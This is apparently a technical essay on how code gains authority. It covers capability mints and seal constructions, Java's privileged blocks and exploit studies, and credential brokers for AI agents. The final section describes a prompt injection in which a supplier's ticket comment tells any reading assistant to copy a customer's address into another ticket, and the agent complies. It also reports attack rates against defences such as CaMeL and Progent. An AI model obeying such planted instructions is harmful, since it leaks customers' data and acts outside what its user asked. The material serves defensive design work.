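A shop that wants to let its customers deposit money and do nothing else can give them an object that has *deposit* but not *getDecr*. If a customer names that object as the source of a payment, line 9 fails, whereas a KeyKOS creator would have accepted a deposit-only key.

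### What a reviewer must confirm

Y's code gains authority at line 10, where it becomes able to call X's *decr*. Until then, it has a reference to X, which offers no direct way to lower X's balance, and an unsealer, which does nothing by itself. The box determines which purse will pay and the unsealer supplies the means, so naming and authority come from different places, as they did at Tymshare.

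The mint's author limited this growth by choosing what to seal. The purse seals *decr*, which can only lower one balance, and never below zero. If the purse sealed a reference to the balance itself, line 10 would let the depositing code set X's balance to any number. Hydra's designers put this choice in the template's list of new rights.

The reviewer's next job is to show that nothing else can perform the step. Morris calls a value local to a region of code if no expression outside the region ever has that value. A value can escape in three ways:

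- The code passes it as an argument to a procedure defined outside the region.
- The code returns it to a caller outside.
- The code stores it in a variable that is not itself local to the region.

No set of rules can determine for every program whether a value escapes, as Morris admits, because the answer may depend on whether some other computation ever finishes. For the mint, it is easy to check. The unsealer appears only in line 10 and the sealer only in line 7, and the code calls each one there without passing it to anyone. *decr* leaves the purse only inside a box. After line 10 opens a box, line 11 calls the contents without passing them on.

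Only line 7 seals anything, so Morris's authentication rule also shows that *take* in line 11 must be some purse's *decr*. The reviewer therefore knows which code line 11 will run, even though the source came from a stranger.

She must then look at the checks and their order. If line 4 tested only that the amount was no more than the balance, a customer could deposit −20 from X into the shop's purse Y. Line 5 would raise X to 120, and line 12 would lower Y to 0. Line 12 must also come last. If the code credited Y before opening the box, a deposit of 30 from the foreign purse Z would raise Y to 50 before failing, and Y would keep the money unless the language undid the change.

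A less obvious mistake is to calculate Y's new balance before line 9 and store it at line 12. If Y held 20, somebody could then deposit 20 from Y into Y itself. The code would calculate 40, *decr* would reduce the balance to 0, and line 12 would set it to 40. In the correct version, the balance falls to 0 and returns to 20.

### A log entry that leaks the unsealed contents

Suppose a programmer wants a record of where each deposit came from and adds a line to the end of *deposit*:

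```
13            log.write(amount, take)
```

Every payment still works, and any test that compares balances will pass. But the log now contains X's *decr*, which has escaped by the first of Morris's routes. After the deposit of 30, anyone who can fetch that entry, even someone who never had a reference to X, can call *take(70)* and reduce X to 0. No purse receives the 70, so the total in X and Y drops from 120 to 50.

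Returning *take* to the caller would be just as wrong, and in some languages it's easy to do by accident. Stefan and Mitchell point out in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ* that in E the return is often implicit, so a reviewer can't just search for the word "return".

Types help only a little here. In a Kotlin version of the mint by the programmer dckc, the sealer's type allows only procedures that take a whole number and return nothing, so the compiler can reject an attempt at line 7 to seal anything else. But a log that accepts any object will still accept *take*.

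The damage depends on which reference gets out:

| What escapes | What its new holder can do |
|---|---|
| X's *decr* | Destroy the money in X |
| The unsealer | Destroy the money in any purse of the currency that she can refer to |
| The sealer | Create money |

Someone with the sealer can seal a false *decr* that subtracts nothing, put it in a forged purse, and deposit 1,000 from that purse into Y. Line 10 opens the box, line 11 does nothing, and Y's balance rises from 20 to 1,020. So although the unsealer is the half that amplifies rights, a reviewer of this mint should worry at least as much about who holds the sealer. The reviewer should also check who can call *makePurse*, which creates money by design.

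### Testing the pair itself

The purse is only as safe as the seals under it. A language can build them in, or programmers can construct them from ordinary objects. Marc Stiegler published a well-known construction in 2004, in which the sealer and unsealer share a private variable called a slot:

```
seal(x):     make a box that, when called, puts x in the slot
unseal(b):   empty the slot
             call b
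             return whatever is in the slot
```

Only a genuine box should be able to fill the slot. Murray tested this in *Analysing Object-Capability Security* with FDR, a program that searches every sequence of messages a small model allows. In the model, Alice has the unsealer and Bob has a box containing a valuable object. Neither should be able to get the object, although both may otherwise do anything their references permit.

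The construction failed when the objects could run at the same time, as programs do in an operating system. FDR found this sequence:

1. Alice asks the unsealer to open something that isn't a box.
2. The unsealer empties the slot.
3. Bob calls his box, which puts the valuable object in the slot.
4. The unsealer calls the thing that Alice supplied, which does nothing and returns.
5. The unsealer reads the slot and gives Alice the valuable object.

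In a model of a language that runs one object at a time, FDR also found a failure at first. It relied on Alice returning from her calls in the wrong order, which the languages in question, Joe-E and Caja, don't allow. After Murray excluded that sequence from the model, the construction passed.

That model left out calls made to the unsealer while it was still working. Murray (2010), in *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*, allowed one such nested call and examined a published version of the construction whose unsealer left the contents in the slot after reading them. Checking it with FDR showed that a later read could pick up those contents. Murray had chosen this version because David Wagner had already found the flaw by hand in 2008. An expert in capability languages had written the code as a teaching example, and its readers had missed the flaw for months.

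In a mint built on those seals, the flaw would allow theft. Suppose Nora has 100 in her purse X and owes a shop 30. A thief asks his own purse to deposit 70 from a forged purse. This calls the forged purse's false box, which prompts the shop to collect the 30 from X. The shop's deposit opens X's box, reduces X's balance to 70, and leaves X's *decr* in the slot. The false box then returns, and the thief's deposit reads *decr* from the slot and uses it to take the remaining 70, though he never had a reference to X or its box.

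The fix is to empty the slot after reading it. With this change the construction passed, and Murray extended the result from a few outside objects to any number of them. The result still assumes that only one object runs at a time and that there is at most one nested call. Murray strongly suspected that more nested calls would do no harm but left the proof for later.

Stefan and Mitchell repeated the analysis with another model checker, Murϕ, and found the same failure when objects run concurrently. They also attacked a version written in the part of E that sends messages between machines. One process kept calling the real box while another presented a false one, and the unsealer released the contents in "negligible time". The attack does not extend to the full language.

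In their repair, each box puts a reference to itself in the slot along with its contents. The unsealer returns the contents only if that reference matches the box it was asked to open. Murϕ found no way around this check in a model with a few objects, none of which could create others. The unsealer no longer opens an object that merely forwards calls to a genuine box, because the references don't match. A badly timed call to another box can also overwrite the slot and make a legitimate request fail, though the contents stay protected.

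Morris had shown in 1973 how to build a pair without a slot, provided the language lets a program put unforgeable marks on objects. The box is a marked procedure that returns its contents only to a caller that supplies a secret password object. The unsealer supplies the password only after verifying the mark, because a false box that received the password could keep it and use it to open every real one. Stiegler's unsealer, by contrast, has to call an object before it can verify that the object is genuine.

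Concurrency complicates the purse as well as the seals, because *deposit* relies on each line finishing before the next begins. The Spritely Institute's software includes a mint modelled on the 2000 paper. When introducing Tallon in *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment*, Christine Lemmer-Webber writes that people have usually presented such mints as needing immediate, local calls. Tallon, who was new to the field, wrote one that uses only delayed messages.

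Murray's models and Stefan and Mitchell's test whether the unsealer returns contents only when it should. They don't include a mint, so they would not catch the faulty log entry, which uses an unsealer that works correctly. Ruling out that kind of error requires reasoning about the code that uses the pair. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017) provides a program logic for this, a set of rules for proving that untrusted code cannot corrupt an object's private state. The mint's author would still have to state what the purses must guarantee, including that no *decr* ever leaves them unsealed.

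## Java's privileged blocks: explicit steps in code too large to review

The mint opens sealed boxes in only one line of its code. But *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024), a proposal for changing the Java platform, reports that more than 1,200 methods (procedures that belong to classes) in Java's standard library had to raise their privileges to do their work. The official way to do this was to put the sensitive operation in a privileged block by calling doPrivileged, so anyone could find these blocks by searching for that word. Java is therefore a good test of whether marking a step is enough to make it auditable.

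Privileged blocks date from when web browsers ran applets, small Java programs downloaded from web pages. The Java runtime, the software that runs Java programs, gave its own library every permission and untrusted applets very few. A component called the Security Manager enforced these limits, which was difficult because applets and the library constantly called each other.

### How stack inspection works

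When one method calls another, the runtime adds the new call to a list named the call stack, and it removes the call when the method returns. The stack therefore shows every call still in progress. Before a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, the library asks the Security Manager to inspect the stack. If *p* is the permission needed, c1 is the most recent call, cn is the oldest, and P(c) is the set of permissions of the class that contains the called method, then:

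allowed if p ∈ P(c1) ∩ P(c2) ∩ … ∩ P(cn)

An applet gains nothing by asking a library method to open a file, because the applet is still on the stack and lacks the permission. Hardy's compiler had the opposite default, since its license applied to every file it opened.

But the library also needs files for its own purposes. Suppose Nora visits a web page whose applet draws a greeting. The applet calls the library method drawText, which calls loadFont, which opens a font file. The applet may not read files, so stack inspection refuses, and no applet can draw text. The library's author can solve this with a privileged block:

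```
loadFont():
    doPrivileged:
        file := open("/fonts/serif")
    build a font from file and return it
```

The inspection now stops at the method that called doPrivileged. If that is call ck, then:

allowed if p ∈ P(c1) ∩ … ∩ P(ck)

| Call on the stack, newest first | May it read the font file? | Checked without the block | Checked with the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
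| loadFont | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| drawText | Yes | Yes | No |
| The applet | No | Yes, so the runtime refuses | No |

The block only removes the limit that the applet imposed. It gives loadFont no permission that the library lacked, because Java still checks loadFont's own permissions. Like Tymshare's "switch hats" call, it lets a programmer specify when a program should use its own authority. This block is safe because the applet cannot influence which file the library opens, and the applet receives a font instead of the open file.

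Mullan and Buckley describe a real case much like the illustrative font example. A program that requests the current local date and time from Java may have no permission to read files. The library must still read its time-zone database, so it uses its own permission.

### When the caller chooses the file

Now suppose that a programmer wants loadFont to support more fonts and lets the caller supply the path:

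```
loadFont(path):
    doPrivileged:
        file := open(path)
    return file
```

The applet can ask for "/home/nora/letter" and read Nora's private letter. The caller designates the file and the block supplies the authority, as happened with Hardy's billing file. A text search still finds the block, but doPrivileged looks the same in both versions, so the reviewer has to find out where *path* comes from.

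Adding a fixed prefix may not help. If the block opens "/fonts/" followed by a name from the caller, on many systems the name "../home/nora/letter" leads out of the fonts directory. If the library instead keeps the path in a variable that other code can change, the applet can change it and then call a version of loadFont that takes no arguments. A safer version of loadFont would accept only names from a list of installed fonts. If an applet has its own font file, the library should open that file outside the block, where the applet's permissions still apply.

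Programmers need to be as careful about what a privileged block returns as about its input. A coding guide from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) gives the example of a method that opens a password file inside a privileged block and returns the open file. Even if the path is fixed, any caller can read the passwords. In the corrected version, the method that opens the file has no privileged block. A second method, which changes a password, contains the block and does not return the open file.

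This is the same kind of escape that a reviewer of the mint must rule out for *decr*. According to SEI, a tool could analyse a privileged block to prove that nothing sensitive leaves it, but only if a programmer has first marked the sensitive information. Identifying such information automatically was beyond the state of the art.

### Methods that checked only the immediate caller

Some library methods raised privileges without any block. A caller-sensitive method changes its behaviour according to which class called it, and some of these methods skipped stack inspection if their immediate caller was trusted. Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues (2017), in *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation*, call this a shortcut. Their example, slightly simplified, has a method that opens files and a convenience method that somebody adds in a later release:

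```
openFile(path):
    if the immediate caller is not library code:
        inspect the stack for permission to read path
    return the open file

openFileFromRoot(name):
    return openFile("/" + name)
```

The runtime inspects the stack and refuses when an applet calls openFile directly. But if the applet calls openFileFromRoot, the immediate caller of openFile is library code, so the runtime doesn't check the applet. This makes openFileFromRoot a confused deputy that will open any file for any caller. Its author wrote one ordinary line that doesn't mention doPrivileged, so a search for that name won't find the method.

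Java's developers introduced such shortcuts for convenience and speed. The shortcuts made ordinary maintenance risky, because moving a line into a new method changes which class is the immediate caller. One method in Java 7 assumed that the relevant caller was at a particular depth in the stack. Developers left comments in the source code warning others not to reorganise the code around it.

Even identifying the immediate caller was difficult. Java's reflection feature lets a program choose a method while running and have library code call it. The immediate caller is then the reflection code, so the runtime must skip past it to find the class that made the request. The runtime determined when to do this by comparing method names with a list that developers maintained by hand. Rose, Thalinger and Chung (2013) describe this arrangement as brittle in *JEP 176*. If the list omitted a method,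 the runtime could wrongly identify trusted reflection code as that method's caller.

Their proposal, which Java 8 adopted, replaced the list with an annotation, a label in the source code that tools can read. Developers put @CallerSensitive on every method that looks up its caller. The runtime can enforce this by throwing an error when a method without the label tries to do so, which can alert a developer who forgot it.

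The annotation gave reviewers a reliable list of caller-sensitive methods, which a tool could use to find the code that calls them. But it marked openFile rather than the line in openFileFromRoot that misused it, and openFile still trusted library code. Rose and colleagues suggested that the annotation might help with wider audits, but left those audits out of the proposal.

The shortcuts remained after the change. Holzinger and colleagues read all 86 methods that examined their callers in a March 2014 build of Java 8, and found that 35 could skip a permission check depending on the caller. Java's secure-coding guidelines listed 75 caller-sensitive methods without indicating which had shortcuts.

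### What attackers exploited

The best evidence about which steps failed comes from attacks. Holzinger, Triller and colleagues (2016), in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, collected 87 published exploits (programs that demonstrate a security flaw by using it). They discarded those they could not get to work and merged duplicates, which left 61. Of these, 56 escaped Java's restrictions completely, three revealed information, and two made the system unavailable.

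The researchers reduced each exploit to its essential code and identified nine recurring weaknesses. Most exploits combined several, so the counts add up to far more than 61:

| Weakness | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Using restricted classes, which belong to the library's internals | 32 |
| Loading classes that should be out of reach | 31 |
| Defining a new class with full privileges | 31 |
| Reaching methods and variables through reflection | 28 |
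| Confused deputies | 22 |
| Caller-sensitive methods | 22 |
| Method handles, an alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Faults in rebuilding stored objects, or confusion about an object's type | 9 |
| Running chosen code with full privileges | 7 |

Confused deputies therefore appear in 22 of the 61 exploits, or 36 per cent. The researchers put seven other exploits, whose deputies let an attacker pass any permission check, in the last row. Including them would raise the count to 29, or nearly half.

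In the 22 exploits, a confused deputy called a caller-sensitive method for the attacker. Typically, the attacker made a library class load a restricted class, gained access to the restricted class's methods, and used them to define a new class with full privileges. The new class could then switch off the Security Manager. Holzinger and colleagues conclude that changing or replacing the caller-sensitive methods would have stopped all 22 exploits.

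In nine cases, the deputy was a library class with a method that ran any method its caller supplied, but always on the library's own object. An attacker could still have the library run any static method, including those of restricted classes, because static methods don't act on an object and Java's reflection ignores the object it is given when it calls one. A reviewer might miss this and think the deputy harmless, since the caller appears to be limited to that object's methods.

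Only four exploits relied on explicit elevation, abusing library code that deliberately raised its privileges and then ran a method of the attacker's choice. All four were on IBM's version of Java. More than 20 exploits used implicit elevation through deputies. Holzinger and colleagues take this as a sign that explicit steps are easier to control, though they call for more thorough studies.

That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. They count exploits rather than measure what share of each kind of step was faulty. One company, Security Explorations, supplied 52 of the original 87, so its researchers' habits may have shaped the totals. Marked steps also failed. *Understanding Caller-Sensitive Method Vulnerabilities* lists unsafe use of doPrivileged among the flaws behind a spike of attacks in late 2012 and early 2013.

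The other three exploits in the last row exposed a limit of stack inspection itself. The attacker set up a separate thread, a sequence of calls with its own stack, in which trusted library code would eventually run the attacker's instructions, such as a script that the library interpreted. Every check succeeded because the attacker's own classes were not on that stack. Stack inspection checks only the methods that have not yet returned, not who chose the values they use. Holzinger and colleagues mention a proposal by Abadi and Fournet that would also count methods that had already finished.

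### Marking every step

In *Hardening Java's Access Control*, Holzinger and colleagues tried to make their build of Java 8 mark every increase in privilege. They removed the shortcuts from 32 of the 35 methods, so that these methods always inspected the stack. Existing library code relied on the shortcuts, so they used a tool to find 1,399 calls to these methods and put each one in a privileged block. They deleted one obsolete method and left the other two unchanged, because each was part of the permission check and, if changed, would have called itself endlessly.

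The change would stop openFileFromRoot if somebody added it later, because the inspection would reach the applet. It also blocked four of the 48 exploits the researchers examined, because those four reached the shortcuts through reflection and the tool had put only direct calls in privileged blocks.

But if openFileFromRoot were already in the library, the tool would put its call in a privileged block too. The applet could still read any file, and the only change would be that the faulty call was marked doPrivileged. The researchers acknowledge this and say that deciding which privileged calls are legitimate is not easy. For the shortcuts it removed, their tool produced a complete list of 1,399 places to check, which they left for later review.

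If a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each of the 1,200 methods that Mullan and Buckley count, one pass would take 300 hours, or less than eight working weeks. One pass would not be enough, though, because the library keeps changing and a block's safety can depend on code elsewhere. For example, a new method might pass a path from an untrusted caller to an existing block. Mullan and Buckley report that the library's developers spent significant time reviewing every change to the methods that checked permissions or raised privileges, and that they also had to audit the implementation of every new feature.

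Review was harder because each block enabled so many permissions. In its ordinary form, doPrivileged names no file or permission, so while the block in loadFont runs, the library can use all its permissions. A mistake about the path therefore exposes every file that the Java process can read. By contrast, Hydra's templates add rights only to objects that the caller passes. If the font code could open files only in the fonts directory, a reviewer would know that a mistake could expose only those files, without having to trace the path.

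Stack inspection created much of the need for these blocks. Because it refuses an operation if any caller lacks permission, the library needs a privileged block wherever it uses a protected resource for its own purposes while serving a restricted program. A library that reads its own fonts, time-zone data and settings needs many of these blocks, even if each one is simple. The shortcuts saved programmers from writing some of them, but hid the steps from reviewers.

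### Why Java's maintainers withdrew the Security Manager

In 2021, OpenJDK's *JEP 411* announced plans to remove Java's Security Manager. It describes "dozens of permissions and hundreds of permission checks" that Java's developers had to keep secure. A later proposal by Mullan and Buckley put the number of methods that check permissions at more than 1,000. Neither proposal explains how the counting was done, and the number of checks need not match the number of methods.

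The Security Manager had lost much of its original purpose with the disappearance of applets. Oracle had removed the browser plug-in that ran them from its version of Java in 2018. OpenJDK argues that the Security Manager offered other programs little protection against current threats. It could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software flaw on a 2020 industry list. Many attacks now use malicious data, which a fully authorised program may mishandle even when no untrusted code is on the stack.

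The permissions were also hard to use. A developer who wanted to restrict only which files a program read still had to work out and grant every other permission it needed. Stack inspection made this worse, because a program also had to hold the permissions its libraries used, unless the libraries' authors had placed privileged blocks carefully. Many developers avoided the problem by granting every permission. Mullan and Buckley say that most of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager did this, though they rely on their experience and give no survey.

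OpenJDK also complained about speed, and benchmarks by Holzinger and colleagues partly support this complaint. Replacing shortcuts with blocks slowed none of the 12 test programs by more than about 1 per cent. But turning on the Security Manager in unmodified Java slowed five of them by 8 to 29 per cent, while the other seven changed by less than 4 per cent. The slowdown therefore came from the checks themselves, not from making the exceptions explicit.

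Foojay's *JEP 411* (2021), an article on a site for Java developers, disputes the decision and claims that existing tools address every criticism except the cost of development. That cost was central to the maintainers' case. They had kept up the reviews for decades and stopped because very few people benefited. The withdrawal therefore shows that a large set of marked steps needs continuing work that somebody must be willing to pay for, not that reviewing the blocks was impossible.

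Developers have been unable to enable the Security Manager since version 24 of Java's development kit (Mullan 2024). If they try to enable it at startup, the runtime reports an error and exits. Older code that calls doPrivileged still works, but the call now only runs the code inside the block, because there is no longer an inspection for it to stop. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* says a future release will remove the remaining interface. Mullan and Buckley recommend confining Java programs from outside, with containers or the operating system's own restrictions. These can keep a whole program away from Nora's letter, but they don't distinguish an applet from the font code that runs in the same process.

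## Agent tools behind a credential broker

The company with the ticketing system has far less code to review than Java's maintainers had, because it can keep the administrator token in a single program. It moves the token from the tool server to a broker, which runs outside the language model and makes every call to the ticketing system. The agent receives a handle instead of a credential. The handle is a long random string that works only at the broker.

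### One handle for Alice and project A

Before Alice asks about the late delivery, she chooses project A on an ordinary web page. The broker uses her own login to confirm that the ticketing system lets her read and comment on tickets in A. It then creates a handle and stores a record of what the handle allows:

```
handle:      k7Qx...
user:        Alice
program:     Alice's agent
project:     A
operations:  read, comment
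expires:     in 10 minutes
```

The agent sees only the string, which is as opaque as a sealed box. To read a ticket, it sends the broker the handle, the operation and the ticket number. The broker then does the following:

1. It finds the record and checks that the handle has not expired.
2. It checks, from the login on the connection, that the caller is Alice's agent.
3. It checks that the record lists the operation.
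4. It checks that the ticket belongs to the project in the record.
5. It attaches the administrator token, sends the request, and logs the user, the program, the operation and the ticket.

Suppose the agent again finds the number B-17 in an old message and asks for that ticket. The first three checks succeed. The fourth fails because the handle covers only A, so the broker never attaches the token. Other routes to project B fail too:

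| Attempt | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent sends its handle with the number B-17 | Step 4 |
| The agent invents a handle | Step 1, because no record matches |
| The agent finds a colleague's handle for B in a message | Step 2, because the record names the colleague's agent |
| Alice asks for a handle for B | Before step 1, because the ticketing system does not let her read B |

Step 4 needs the most care. If tickets keep their numbers when they move between projects, ticket A-9 may now belong to project B, and a broker that checks only the letter A would release it. A safer broker queries the ticketing system for A-9 within project A and receives no result if the ticket has moved.

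An agent could also work out which tickets exist in B if the broker answered "no such ticket" for some numbers and "not allowed" for others. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), which proposes a similar wallet for agents' credentials, recommends the same message for every denial.

Alice, not the agent, chose the project. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) supports this precaution with tests of several defences on 15 openly available language models. One defence, Progent, has the agent's own model write the policy that limits its tool calls. Attacks got past Progent on 14 of the 15 models. Its policies were also too strict in places, and the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 59.4 to 43.8 per cent.

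### Tokens that name both Alice and the program

If step 4 has a bug, the administrator token still opens every project. The company can limit the damage by having the broker use a token that covers only what Alice may do. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to get one, known as RFC 8693. The broker sends an authorisation server the token that Alice's agent presented and a second token that identifies the broker. It also names the service it wants to call and the scope, meaning the operations it needs. If the server agrees, it issues a new token with contents like these:

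```
for:       ticketing system
user:      Alice
actor:     broker
             earlier actor: Alice's agent
scope:     read tickets in project A
expires:   in 60 seconds
```

The ticketing system would now refuse the request for B-17 even if the broker passed it on by mistake. Its log could also show that the broker acted for Alice, whereas the request appeared under the administrator's name in the old log.

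Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the token identifies only Alice and the ticketing system cannot detect that a program is acting for her. Impersonation limits the broker to Alice's rights equally well but leaves a less complete record.

The authorisation server sets the new token's lifetime, which is one minute in one of the standard's examples and an hour in another. The server usually issues no refresh token, so the broker needs a new exchange to extend the access. A short lifetime is useful because cancelling Alice's original token does not necessarily cancel the tokens the broker obtained with it.

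A broker that requests several scopes at several services is requesting every combination of them. If it asks for "read" and "comment" at both the ticketing system and a wiki, it is requesting four rights, even if it needs only two. The standard forbids services from basing access decisions on earlier actors, so the token names Alice's agent only for information. If the company lets Alice delete tickets but does not want her agent to, the authorisation server must leave deletion out of the scope.

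The standard also leaves many choices to each company, including whether a token names an actor. Since 2025, several people have submitted proposals for agents to the IETF, which publishes internet standards. These proposals, called Internet-Drafts, expire after six months unless someone renews them, and the ones described here are not standards.

- Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, add the agent's identity to the request for Alice's consent, and require the agent to prove that identity when it collects the token. Their draft expired in February 2026.
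- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* uses separate fields for the registered application, the person who authorised the action and the program that performs it.
- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add rules for preserving and validating the list of actors as a request passes through several programs. They offer six versions, some of which disclose only part of the list.
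- Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, ties each token to one service and one holder, and uses token exchange to narrow its authority as agents pass it on.
- Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, adds evidence of the user's consent to a chain of delegation, which would give an auditor something to check besides the token.

Because so many drafts overlap, a company that builds a broker now has to choose its own conventions. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, argues that no current specification explains how the existing pieces fit together, and proposes another profile to do so. Some companies already combine existing standards without one. According to *AI Identity* (2026), Block runs OAuth in production together with SPIFFE, a standard that gives each program its own verifiable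 identity.

### Brokers that release short-lived credentials

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) has the most detailed broker design among these proposals. It is another individual draft and was due to expire on 30 September 2026. An agent sends the broker a signed request that states the service, the operation, the resource and how long it needs access. One part of the broker decides whether to approve the request, and another part holds the credentials. Low-risk requests are approved automatically. Riskier ones need a person's approval, and for the most dangerous, that person must also prove their identity with a security key.

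Hartman describes three ways to supply the access. The broker can make the call itself, as in the ticketing example. It can use the real credential to obtain a short-lived token and give that to the agent, the method he recommends. For old services that support neither, it can hand over the real credential and try to revoke it afterwards, which he discourages.

| Arrangement | What it adds to the agent's access | For how long | What record it leaves |
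|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange with delegation | A token limited to one user's rights at a named service | As long as the issuer sets | Names of the user and the acting program in the token |
| Broker makes the call | The result of one call, with no credential | That call | Request, decision, approver and use in the broker's log |
| Broker issues a short-lived token | A narrow token for direct calls | 60 seconds in Hartman's examples, with no renewal | The broker's log and the service's own |
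| Broker lends the real credential | Everything that the credential allows | Until revocation succeeds | The broker's log, with a warning flag |

The broker can refuse to issue credentials while its log is unavailable, so that an attacker cannot avoid leaving a record by disabling the log. It can also tie each token to a private key that the agent must use to sign its calls, which makes a stolen token useless without the key.

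Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, illustrates the benefit of a broker with an agent that reads performance measurements, queries a database, opens tickets and notifies staff. Without a broker, the agent always holds credentials for all four services. With a broker, an attacker who hijacks the agent while it reads the measurements gets only one read-only token, which expires within a minute. Hartman adds that the attacker cannot move on to the other services because the credentials for them do not exist yet.

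This claim holds for an attacker who steals the token and leaves, but a hijacked agent can request the next credential from the broker. Querying the database and notifying staff are part of the agent's normal work, so its requests would match its identity, policy and past behaviour. If the company had classed them as low-risk, the broker would approve them automatically.

### A request that Alice did not make

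The repaired ticketing tool has the same weakness. Suppose a supplier can comment on ticket A-12 and read A-3, but cannot read A-9, which contains a customer's address. He writes a comment on A-12 telling any assistant that reads it to copy the address from A-9 into a comment on A-3. When Alice asks about the delivery, her agent reads A-12 and the model follows the supplier's instruction. Both operations pass the broker's checks, because the handle is valid, the agent is hers, the operations are on the list, and all three tickets belong to A. A token limited to Alice's rights would not help, as in the earlier invoice case.

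*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes two graphs that a check at the tool call needs. The first records who gave authority to whom, from Alice to her agent to the broker. The second records where information came from, such as Alice's request or the supplier's comment. Handles and token exchange record only the first graph, but a broker also needs the second to stop the supplier.

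CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) supplies this information. It builds on Simon Willison's design, which divides the agent's work between two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the contents of a ticket. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.

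Suppose Alice asks her agent to send Bob the delivery date in ticket A-12. Somewhat simplified, the privileged model writes:

```
ticket := readTicket("A-12")
date   := quarantined model finds the delivery date in ticket
sendMessage(recipient = "Bob", text = date)
```

The supplier's comment is inside *ticket*, which the privileged model never reads, so the comment cannot add a line that reads A-9 or writes to A-3. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can make only the sequences of tool calls that its program already allows.

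The values still need checking, because untrusted text may supply a recipient or the contents of a message. When the interpreter calculates a new value *v* from *x* and *y*, it combines their origins:

origins(v) = origins(x) ∪ origins(y)

Each value also carries a list of who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels "capabilities", although they are notes about data, not references that grant access. Before a tool runs, the interpreter applies a policy to the arguments and their labels. For sendMessage, the company might write:

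allowed if origins(recipient) = {Alice's request} and recipient ∈ readers(text)

Here "Bob" comes from Alice's request, and the call goes ahead if Bob is allowed to read A-12. If Alice had asked the agent to send the date to the contact listed in the ticket, the recipient would come from the ticket and the call would break the rule. The interpreter can then block the call or prompt her to confirm it, as the technology news site TechSpot explains.

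The labels do not show whether a value is true. The supplier can write a false delivery date in A-12, and CaMeL will send it to Bob because Alice asked for whatever date the ticket contained. This resembles the one-line deputy of Rajani and colleagues, which copied a value that the adversary had chosen. A policy could forbid the copying, but it would also block the task Alice requested.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

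Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design after seeing little progress for two and a half years. The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging software, where testers can insert attackers' instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of completed tasks in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest. Some later tests confirm the security but show a much larger loss.

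*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test in which none of 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The system that the paper proposes, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Xu and colleagues ran CaMeL on their 15 models, 13 of which were small enough to run cheaply. With CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 20 of 13,935 trials, compared with 2,322 without a defence. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4 to 24.9 per cent, and the agents processed more than three times as much text. The models often failed to write a program that would run. In the worst case, this happened in 68 per cent of trials, because the model returned no code at all.

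Both results probably make CaMeL look worse than it would with a leading model, because they come from researchers with a competing design and used small models, which are bad at writing programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five commercial models on a separate benchmark of industrial tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

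The security figures also need some caution. In an AgentDojo variant that Peters-Gill and colleagues built for groups of agents, GPT-5.5 with no defence resisted all 949 attacks, which suggests that the attacks are too easy for newer models. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's inserted instructions replace information that the task needs, such as the bill the user wants to pay, so no agent could finish the task. Scores for work completed under attack are therefore too low for every system.

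CaMeL has particular trouble when the plan depends on what the agent reads. If Alice asks it to do whatever ticket A-12 requires, the privileged model has to write the program without seeing the ticket. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection*, an essay on the design, gives a similar example with email and adds that the quarantined model sometimes lacks the context to extract the right information. The privileged model must also be given the format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to all the tool descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

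Operating a desktop computer is harder still, because the program must account for many possible screens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for these tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, versus 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a model's judgement. An attacker cannot add a branch, but text on the screen may influence which one the program takes.

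*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) criticises CaMeL for several other limits. CaMeL trusts everything in the user's request, including text that a swindler has persuaded her to paste into it. It does not inspect the final answer, so a hidden instruction could reappear in a summary and Alice might act on it. Information can also leak without passing through a labelled value. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Each tool also needs its own policy, so a company with hundreds of tools must write hundreds of policies and keep them consistent.

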